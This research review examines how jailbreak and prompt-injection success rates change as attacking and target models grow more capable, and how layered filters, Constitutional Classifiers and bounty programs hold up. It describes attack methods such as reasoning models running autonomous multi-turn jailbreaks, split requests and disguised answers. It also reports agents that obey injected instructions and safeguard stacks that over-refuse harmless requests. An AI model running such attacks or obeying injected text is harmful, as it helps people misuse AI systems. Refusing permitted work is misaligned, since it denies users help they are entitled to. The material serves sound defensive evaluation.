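Suppose a developer releases three models that score 0.898, 0.95 and 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, and tests each with an attacker that scores 0.898. The log-odds of these scores are 2.18, 2.94 and 3.89. Against the second model the gap is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, which is an ASR of 11%. The table gives this result along with some other pairings:

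| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.898 | 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.898 | 0.98 | −1.72 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.98 | 0.898 | +1.72 | 90% |

The developer's chart would fall from 31% to 11% to 2% because the attacker stayed the same while the new models became more capable. This would look like steady progress in safety, but the chart would have stayed flat at 31% if the developer had used an attacker as capable as each new model. In the notation used earlier, the attacking model is part of the threat regime A, so an evaluator who never updates it has measured only f(s, A₀, B₀).

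The falling chart still correctly predicts how people with nothing better than the old attacker will fare. It is misleading only as a forecast of what people with newer models could do.

The last row shows a model that stays in use while attackers improve. Its weights and safety training don't change, but the predicted ASR against it rises from 31% to 90%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that better open models increase the risk to existing systems.

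Real attackers may not have a model as good as the target. If they always lag by the same gap, the predicted ASR is lower than for an equally capable attacker but stays the same across generations. An attacker whose odds of a correct answer are always half the target's would succeed about 12% of the time, however capable both became. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the length of the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in July 2026 that open models had come closer to the leading models on hacking tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the bigger jumps that leading models have made since. The lag could also be longer or shorter for jailbreaking, which is a different skill from hacking.

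### Does a knowledge test measure attack and defense?

The evidence that more capable attackers succeed more often is stronger than the evidence that more capable targets resist better. Fitting a line to a single target holds that target's score constant, so the slope reflects only the effect of improving the attacker. The claim about targets comes from comparing models that also differ in how their developers trained them. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so either could explain why they resist better.

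Four early Llama models break the trend. In the tests described earlier, PAIR rarely succeeded against the chat versions of Llama 2, even though they are weak by later standards. Strong refusal training can apparently make up for a low benchmark score.

Anthropic's 2022 study with human attackers, described earlier, also counts against a simple link between capability and resistance. The attackers were equally skilled whatever the size of the model, so if the capability gap alone determined resistance, every version should have become harder to attack as it grew, but only the version trained with human feedback did. Perhaps capability protects a model only after its developer has taught it what to refuse. Some of the attacks described earlier, such as those using an invented code, even work better on more capable targets because they rely on the target's abilities, whereas the four attacks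 in this study rely mainly on the attacker's.

The score becomes a poor measure near the top of the scale. If the third model in the example scored 0.97 instead of 0.98, the predicted ASR for the 0.898 attacker would double from 2.3% to 4.6%. A few wrong answers in the benchmark's key could easily lower a model's score by 0.01. The formula is more dependable for models with middling scores, where the same error would barely change the gap.

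Attack skill can also improve without any change in general knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues found that better attack methods shift the curve. If a new method added 1 to b, an invented figure, the ASR against the three generations of targets would be 55%, 25% and 6% instead of 31%, 11% and 2%. The attacker's benchmark score would be the same, but it would do as well as an attacker using the old method with 1.8 times its odds of answering a benchmark question correctly.

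A specially trained attacker could get a similar benefit. The reinforcement learning that Nasr and colleagues used on their attacker teaches a model little about the subjects MMLU-Pro tests, such as physics and law, so the model's score would be a poor measure of its new skill. Nobody has plotted how such attackers perform against a range of targets, so it isn't known whether they follow a higher curve of the same shape or a different pattern.

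The 31% for equal models is also specific to these attacks, this judge and 25 attempts. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, a 7B model that rewrote its prompts broke a target of about the same size on 97% of requests within ten steps. The two results don't contradict each other, because such figures depend on the requests, the judge and the models. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the risk to a new product from the median fit alone.

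### Will human attackers fall behind?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that attackers with fixed capability, such as people, may become ineffective as models improve. The first three rows of the table roughly illustrate this. The score of 0.898 matches an estimate of how human experts would score on MMLU, the easier benchmark from which MMLU-Pro was developed.

This is a weak basis for placing people on the curve. The estimate combines experts in many fields, and no single person would score that high in all of them. It also comes from the easier test, so the corresponding MMLU-Pro score is probably lower. Most importantly, the slope was measured on language models. A model that scores higher is usually better at many other things too, including writing attacks, but a person can be bad at physics questions and excellent at getting someone to break a rule.

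Unlike the attackers in the study, people can also spend weeks on a problem, making far more than 25 attempts, and they invent the methods that shift the curve. As a group, people outdid the automated search in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, but the strongest models then were weaker than today's, so that result doesn't refute a forecast about later models.

A person who attacks with the help of a model also becomes more capable as the model improves. Someone who lets the model write the prompts, and steps in when it gets stuck, should do at least as well as the model alone. The forecast is most convincing for people working entirely by hand, and many developers have tested their products this way. If those developers see fewer successful attacks each year, their models may still be no safer against attackers with better tools.

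### Reasoning models that attack on their own

Earlier automated attacks usually gave the attacking model a search procedure, a list of strategies or special training. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models only written instructions. Each model planned its own attack and held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, with no further supervision. The attackers could reason before each message, and the targets could see the whole conversation but not that reasoning.

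The benchmark had 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime and weapons. Three language models judged each reply on a scale from 0 to 5. A reply counted as a success only if it got the top score, which required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. This standard is much stricter than *HarmBench*'s, where a clear but poor attempt at the task is enough.

The headline ASR is 97.14%, or all but two of the requests. It counts a request as broken if any of the four attackers succeeded against any of the nine targets, so each request had 36 conversations in which to fail. It says little about how well a particular attacker does against a particular target. The separate figures for attackers are more useful, though each still counts a success against any of the nine targets:

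| Attacker | Requests broken | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 |

General ability is unlikely to explain why Qwen3 did so badly. For it to do so under the median fit, DeepSeek-R1's odds of a correct answer would have to be five to eleven times Qwen3's, depending on how often the targets failed on the same requests. That difference is larger than one would expect between two strong reasoning models of the same period. Hagendorff and colleagues found other reasons in the conversations. Qwen3's messages often revealed its planned tactics to the target, despite instructions to hide them. Sometimes Qwen3 also mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

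The successful attackers also differed in persistence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognized the jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which helps explain why it had the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. An attacker's persistence matters, and a knowledge benchmark doesn't measure it.

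Capability also doesn't explain the differences between targets. Counting all four attackers together, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring harmful reply to 2.86% of the requests, compared with 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B and 90% for DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 is newer and more capable than the Llama model. As with the four early Llama models in the larger study, training seems to have mattered more than benchmark scores.

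To check that the attackers were responsible for the harmful replies, Hagendorff and colleagues also sent each request directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of replies with the top harm score, at 4.28%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant of the nine models to the attackers, had the third-highest average harm score in this test, so testing only direct requests would have ranked it among the weakest.

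This control shows that the conversations made a big difference, but not whether the attackers' reasoning did, because the team didn't test an attacker without reasoning. An ordinary chat model might also do fairly well with a conversation that starts innocently and escalates. The attackers mostly used strategies suggested in their instructions, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose.

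The judging adds some uncertainty because the three judges agreed only moderately and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also an attacker and a target. This uncertainty probably matters more for small differences, such as the three points between DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, than for the gap between Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3.

Hagendorff and colleagues worry about what they call alignment regression, in which each new generation of reasoning models weakens the protections of earlier ones. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, since all four attackers came from about the same time, but its results are consistent with a fixed model becoming more vulnerable as attackers improve. Using reasoning models as attackers also reduces the skill needed, because anyone who can write a paragraph of instructions can start such an attack. To keep up, evaluators therefore have to update the attacking model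 regularly and check that it actually attempts the attack.

### A parallel from network security

Hacking tests are a cleaner example of a target that stays the same while the attacker improves. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose design had gone through a security review, and its builders did not deliberately add a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All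 12 Tests* (2026).

The models worked without human help, but the conditions favoured them. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe the versions available to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A well-defended company would have people and software looking for intruders, and they might well notice an attack that long.

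The token budget also matters. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on earlier ranges, it allowed 100 million tokens per run, and the model was still making progress at that limit. A model that fails at one budget might succeed at a larger one, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result of zero doesn't prove that it was incapable of compromising the network.

A jump from no successes to no failures also makes the difference between the models look more abrupt than it may be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty:

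| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was much better at every level except the last, Elite, where neither model solved anything. The measured difference between the two models therefore depends on which level is tested, ranging from none on Elite to the largest possible on Zero Energy.

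## Have any defenses held up as attackers improved?

Some defenses have held up against the attackers who tried them, but "held up" can mean different things. It can mean that nobody broke the defense during the test, though the attackers may have been weak. It can mean that breaking it took more resources than before, which protects only against attackers who lack those resources. Or it can mean that only people with unusual access broke it, in which case most outsiders may be unable to do the same.

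### Training on varied attacks

He et al. traced the failure of earlier prompt injection defenses to pattern-matching and built a defense called RETA, which trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. With RETA, six adaptive black-box attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 32.1% without a defense, and 3.75% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 14.2%.

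RETA's training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model learns by reinforcement learning to write injections that hijack an undefended copy of the target. To keep the attacker from settling on a few templates, as in the case described earlier, RETA also rewards it for novelty. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and a program tries to account for that description using a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. A judge then scores how fully the dictionary explains the injection, from 1 to 5, and the attacker earns

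novelty reward = 1 − (score − 1)/4

A fully familiar strategy scores 0 and an unexplained one scores 1. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary to cover successful strategies it had explained poorly, so a new strategy soon stops scoring highly.

In the second stage, the defender trains on the injections that worked. After reading outside material, it writes down whether any of the material is meant to redirect it and whether its next action follows from the user's request alone. It earns rewards for not doing the attacker's task, for finishing the user's task and, with less weight, for sound reasoning. Without the reward for finishing the user's task, the defender could score well by giving up whenever it saw something suspicious.

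The averages come from few successful attacks. He and colleagues ran each attack on 40 cases per model, so 2.92% is 7 successes in 240 tests and 3.75% is 9. MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, allowed 30 successes on the Qwen model, so RETA was clearly harder to break there. On the Llama model, MetaSecAlign allowed 12, and the difference from RETA could easily be chance. However, the agent on the Qwen model finished the user's task in 55.8% of attacked runs under RETA, compared with 69.2% under MetaSecAlign.

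The attackers were also fairly weak. He and colleagues chose cases in which at least one fixed injection had already hijacked the undefended model, yet their adaptive attacks had average success rates of only 32.1% and 14.2% against those models. On the same benchmark, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against undefended models 75% to 100% of the time. The small models' limited ability can't explain much of this gap, because they had already carried out the attacker's task in these cases.

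Nobody tested RETA against gradient attacks, human red-teamers, or attacks spanning several sessions. In one of the six attacks, a model with only 4B parameters wrote the injections, so a more capable attacker is an obvious next test. The size range, one 4B model and one 8B model from different families, is too narrow to show a trend.

In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. A stronger attacker might exploit this weakness. The training rewarded good reasoning and good outcomes separately, without checking that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

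### When do extra layers help?

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the condition under which this works. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each lets through 10%. If they fail independently, ρ is 0 and only 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 5.5%. If they always fail on the same inputs, ρ is 1 and the second safeguard adds nothing.

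Even this formula can mislead, because it assumes that both safeguards receive the same prompts. An attacker who knows about both will look for a prompt that gets past both, and some safeguards change the text that later ones receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the full stack of safeguards as well as its parts.

The stack had seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Two checked for odd text, and two were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. The others were a system prompt encouraging refusal, a vote over altered copies of the prompt, and an 8B guard model trained to recognize harmful requests and replies. The attacker knew which defense it faced and used a genetic search on 100 harmful requests, repeated three times. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 65% with the vote, and 3% with the guard model. The other five safeguards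 made no clear difference.

| Stack | Measure | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no guard model | Attack success rate | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | Attack success rate | 2% | 2% |
| All seven | Harmless requests refused | 60% | 83% |

Together, the six weaker safeguards did slightly better than the best of them alone, which let through 65%. But they achieved less than half of the improvement that the separate tests predicted. With the guard model included, the stack did no better than the guard model alone, within the precision of the test. The stack also refused ten times as many harmless requests as the undefended model, which refused 8%.

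The guard model's 3% didn't hold up against another attacker. When a language model rewrote the requests, using about a thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search, it got past the guard 19% of the time. That attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard at all, so the guard was stopping very little of it. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already tuned on the bare model.)

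On this evidence, a developer could not easily measure which safeguards complement each other. The weaker safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, but the results of two runs of the same attack on the undefended model were also correlated, at 0.62. Most of the overlap seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place.

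On Llama-2-7B, a more cautious model, none of 300 attacks succeeded against the seven-layer stack, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Both target models are small and old. Better-tuned safeguards on a current model might combine more usefully, but testing that would require attacking the whole stack.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most heavily tested deployed defense is probably Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that monitor conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to make a weapon, so Anthropic treats an isolated leak as much less serious.

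In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution", and had language models generate examples of each. They translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreak techniques, so that the filters would learn more than one wording.

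The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One reported jailbreak seemed to meet this standard, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful text.

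The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. An improved version increased the share of real traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points, though it raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without it. But the thousands of hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, so they are not direct evidence about the improved version.

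Further testing did break the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems, each attacked by people trying to get answers to eight questions. In this paper, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

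| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the program | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The separate filters had trouble with requests split into harmless-looking pieces and with answers in disguised language. The four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find. A filter that reads the answer together with the request can catch more of the disguised answers, and the one universal jailbreak against it took 100 hours to find. The last system screens all traffic with a probe on the protected model's internal state and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter.

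People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking that last system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody fully broke the defense in the test, but this result is weaker evidence that the system is tougher than its predecessors. At the rate measured for the two-filter cascade, attackers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about half the time. Even at the rate for the separate filters, they would find one or none about one time in nine. The gain in efficiency is much clearer, since the probe system adds only 3.5% as much computing as the separate filters did.

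Whether a bounty program finds a jailbreak also depends on who joins it. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-filter cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues say that expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The AI Security Institute has since reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Human attackers had earlier spent over 3,700 hours on those classifiers and fully succeeded once.

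Getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks that split up requests and disguise answers affected Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This wide difference suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

### Hours, dollars and inside access

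The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a defense by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In tests concerning biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one leading system and over 7 hours for another released six months later, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). They broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

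That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, which is evidence of a defense that became harder to break. But it compares only two systems in one of the best-defended areas, so it isn't a growth rate. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and experts often found the same system easier to break outside biology. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

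The extra protection also did not come automatically with more capable models. AISI compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. This fits the earlier cases in which training mattered more than benchmark scores.

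The safety research organisation FAR.AI also measured attackers' effort, but in money, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak. The $14,000 is a lower bound under the test's conditions. That amount would deter a casual attacker but hardly a government or a well-funded group.

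AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 gave a very different impression. Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model), says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to launch. AISI developed some of them within hours, using extensive grey-box access, meaning some inside information or privileges that ordinary users lack. This can be compatible with FAR.AI's result, because the two groups worked under different conditions. A developer can reasonably say that an ordinary user would find such attacks harder to develop. The result is still a warning, because an attack found with inside access may need no special access to use.

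Several other breaks of recent models have come to light:

- AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours, according to CybersecAsia.
- AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and CybersecAsia reports that Anthropic later updated its filter to block it.
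- Anthropic also examined a researcher's examples of harmful output attributed to Fable 5 and said it had found no evidence of anyone getting truly dangerous content past its safeguards, SecurityWeek reports.

AI Frontiers describes the alleged jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal as narrow. A narrow jailbreak wouldn't contradict FAR.AI's finding, which concerned only universal jailbreaks.

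### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Some system cards now report attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, which makes them much more useful. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rival models had rates of up to 92%.

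If every independent attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the defense would have failed within 100 attempts in about 99% of cases. But it still held after 100 attempts in over a third of cases, so some cases were evidently much harder than others, as in the earlier examples of repeated attempts.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that resistance to attack can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards helped, but persistent attackers still got through more often than not.

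Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 later achieved the lowest attack rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. It also reports that the model scored between two of its other models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests, so Mythos 5 wasn't the safest of the three in every setting.

### Refusing more and resisting better

A model can also improve its score by replying less often. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, and ran two attacks in full on all three models. In tree search, an attacking model writes many versions of a request, then develops some and drops others based on the target's replies. Persuasion rewrites the request once, without feedback. An attack counted as successful if at least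 four of five judge models rated the reply as harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

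Fable 5 seems to resist persuasion better than Opus 4.8 when it replies, but its large advantage under tree search came mostly from empty responses, which can't be harmful. It returned an empty response to nearly half of the attempts in the two attacks combined. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the two models were almost level under tree search, while Fable 5 still did better under persuasion.

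The comparison is imperfect because each model replied to a different set of prompts. An empty response protects the public as well as any other refusal, but the difference matters to a developer who wants the next version to be more forthcoming, since that would remove much of Fable 5's lead under tree search. The test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests Fable 5 refuses.

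Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. Fable 5 resisted both attacks better than Opus 4.8 overall, but not on every subject. For requests to help develop software exploits, the two attacks together succeeded on 21.9% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and none against Fable 5. On misinformation, Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models, with 21.7% of attempts succeeding.

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is the clearest example of a model becoming more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. On requests that endanger children, tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while persuasion's rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. A developer who tested only tree search would have reported that the new model was nearly twice as safe on this subject.

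Part of the increase could come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. The exact size of the increase under persuasion is therefore uncertain. A stronger attacker wouldn't explain why tree search became less successful on child safety, so at least that improvement probably comes from Fable 5.1 itself. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the remaining change also comes from Fable 5.1.

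## What may a claim about safety at scale say?

A claim about safety can cover only the models, attacks and budgets that somebody has tested, unless a mathematical argument or the design of the system extends it. Written out in full, such a claim is much longer than "the defense works at every size". Here is an invented example:

> This claim covers the 1B, 8B and 70B versions of model M, released in May 2026 with filter F. The attacker sees only the replies but knows how F works, and makes up to 1,000 queries per request using attacks X and Y, re-optimized for each size. This attacker succeeds on at most 5% of requests in category Z, with 95% confidence for each size. Judge J decided what counted as a success, and people checked a sample of its decisions. Testing ended on 1 October 2026.

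Changing any one of these conditions can change the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of safeguards, attacker and target model.

Supporting the 5% limit takes only 59 requests, drawn at random from the category. If the attacks fail on all 59 with the whole budget spent on each, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate is just under 5%. At 1,000 queries per request, the test uses 59,000 queries for each model size.

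### Rewriting "robustness does not depend on model size"

*HarmBench* reported that robustness is independent of model size. A bounded version of that finding would be:

> In 2024, four attack methods were tested at fixed settings on six families of open models, from 7B to 70B parameters. Their success rates, judged mainly by a 13B language model, did not correlate with model size.

This is still incomplete, because a test can miss a correlation that exists. A claim of no effect should therefore give the largest effect consistent with the data. Suppose two models each have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on 400 requests. If the two samples are independent, the measured difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +4 percentage points. With 100 requests per model, the interval is about −8 to +8. An evaluator with 400 requests per model can say that the two rates are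 within about 4 points of each other, but not that they are equal.

Anyone making a claim about size also has to state whether the developer trained all the sizes in the same way. If the training differed, the claim describes a range of products and doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack fails 200 times in a row. If its true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

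(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate is 1.5%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.015)^100 ≈ 78%

A perfect test record is thus compatible with a defense that usually fails against a moderately persistent attacker. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of attempts:

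| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.051% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the evaluator tried each of 200 requests once, the 1.5% applies to the average across requests, and the 78% is the worst case, in which all requests are equally likely to succeed. At the other extreme, 1.5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the success rate after 100 attempts is still 1.5%. SABER normally estimates how success rates vary between requests, but it needs some successes to do so.

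Repeated attempts at the same few requests are weaker evidence about other requests than the same number of attempts spread over different requests. If an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 20 requests and all 200 fail, the evaluator has only 20 independent requests to generalize from. The upper bound on the share of similar requests that would succeed within ten attempts is 14%.

The bound of 1.5% per attempt also depends on the judge recognizing every success. If the judge misses one in five, the bound rises to 1.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be as high as 85%.

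Finally, the bound applies only to the attack that was tested. On an undefended GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed in all 80 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate, but the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 75% of the time.

### How to make a claim cover more

An evaluator who tests a defense at one attack budget can often report the attack success rate at every smaller budget without running more attempts. If the test allows up to 1,000 attempts per request, the evaluator can record which attempt first succeeds on each request and plot the success rate against the number of attempts. Readers can then look up the budget they care about and see whether the curve is still rising at 1,000 attempts.

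An attack used for comparisons should succeed sometimes but not always. Howe and colleagues chose attack strengths accordingly. Alotaibi and Ahmed worked mainly with Vicuna-7B, which is fairly easy to break, because several safeguards almost never failed on a more cautious model. Without failures, they could not have calculated whether two safeguards fail on the same inputs. An attack of middling strength is good for ranking models but is little help in estimating the danger from a determined attacker, so a safety claim also needs results from the strongest attack available.

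A claim that compares model sizes needs an attack tuned separately for each size, with similar care. It also has to define "the same budget", since counting steps and counting operations can give different answers.

Developers should also hold out some types of attack during development and use them only for testing. A test that only placed attack strings at the end of the prompt would have missed the main weakness of Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained models. Once a developer changes the defense in response to a held-out attack, that attack is no longer held out, so an outside group should ideally choose new ones. Nasr and colleagues warn against making their own automated attacks a design target.

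### When to test again

A claim should name the events that would make it out of date. Each of these affects a particular part of it:

| Event | What it changes in the claim |
|---|---|
| A more capable open-weight model appears | The attacks, since anyone can use it to write them |
| Somebody publishes a new attack method | The attacks |
| Computing gets cheaper | The budget a real attacker can afford |
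| The design of the defense becomes public | The attacker's knowledge |
| The developer retrains the model, extends its context window or connects it to new software | The system under test |
| A review finds successes that the judge missed | The measured success rate |

The first event is easy to overlook because nothing about the defended product changes, only the capability gap between attacker and target.

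A fixed date for retesting is a useful backstop in case nobody notices an event. A developer can also watch for new weaknesses continuously. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument relies on a continuing signal of risk after release, such as a jailbreak bounty program. If the estimated risk gets too high, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts the product.

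### How strong should the assumed attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues take their standard from cryptography and don't count a defense as secure if a day of ordinary computing can break it. Cryptographers assume that an attacker is well equipped and knows how the system works, but they can still call a code secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can provide. The team accepts that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers, but doesn't think this makes them robust.

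Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, start from a product that has to serve honest users as well as resist attackers. They treat each visit as a session of one or more prompts and measure two things. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never succeed, and the session completion rate (SCR) is the share of honest sessions that the defense never interrupts. A developer then tries to maximize

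V = (1 − λ) · AFR + λ · SCR

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usability. Suppose one filter stops 95% of attackers but lets only 70% of honest sessions finish, while a milder one manages 80% and 98%. With λ = 0.5, the milder filter wins by 0.89 to 0.83. With λ = 0.1, which might suit a system with dangerous abilities, the strict filter wins by 0.93 to 0.82.

The data came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. In late 2024, 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts, with the model and type of application assigned at random. The hardest level combined a check for certain words, a second model to detect malicious behaviour and a strict set of instructions. Of the players who reached it, 2.9% to 6.4% passed it, depending on the application.

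Pfister and colleagues then calculated the effect that ending a session after a few flagged prompts would have had. With a limit of three, the combined defense would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every individual check, because those players had already triggered it several times. Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a summary by the security company where the team works, says the benefit is that attackers no longer get unlimited attempts. Rate limits and account bans work on the same principle.

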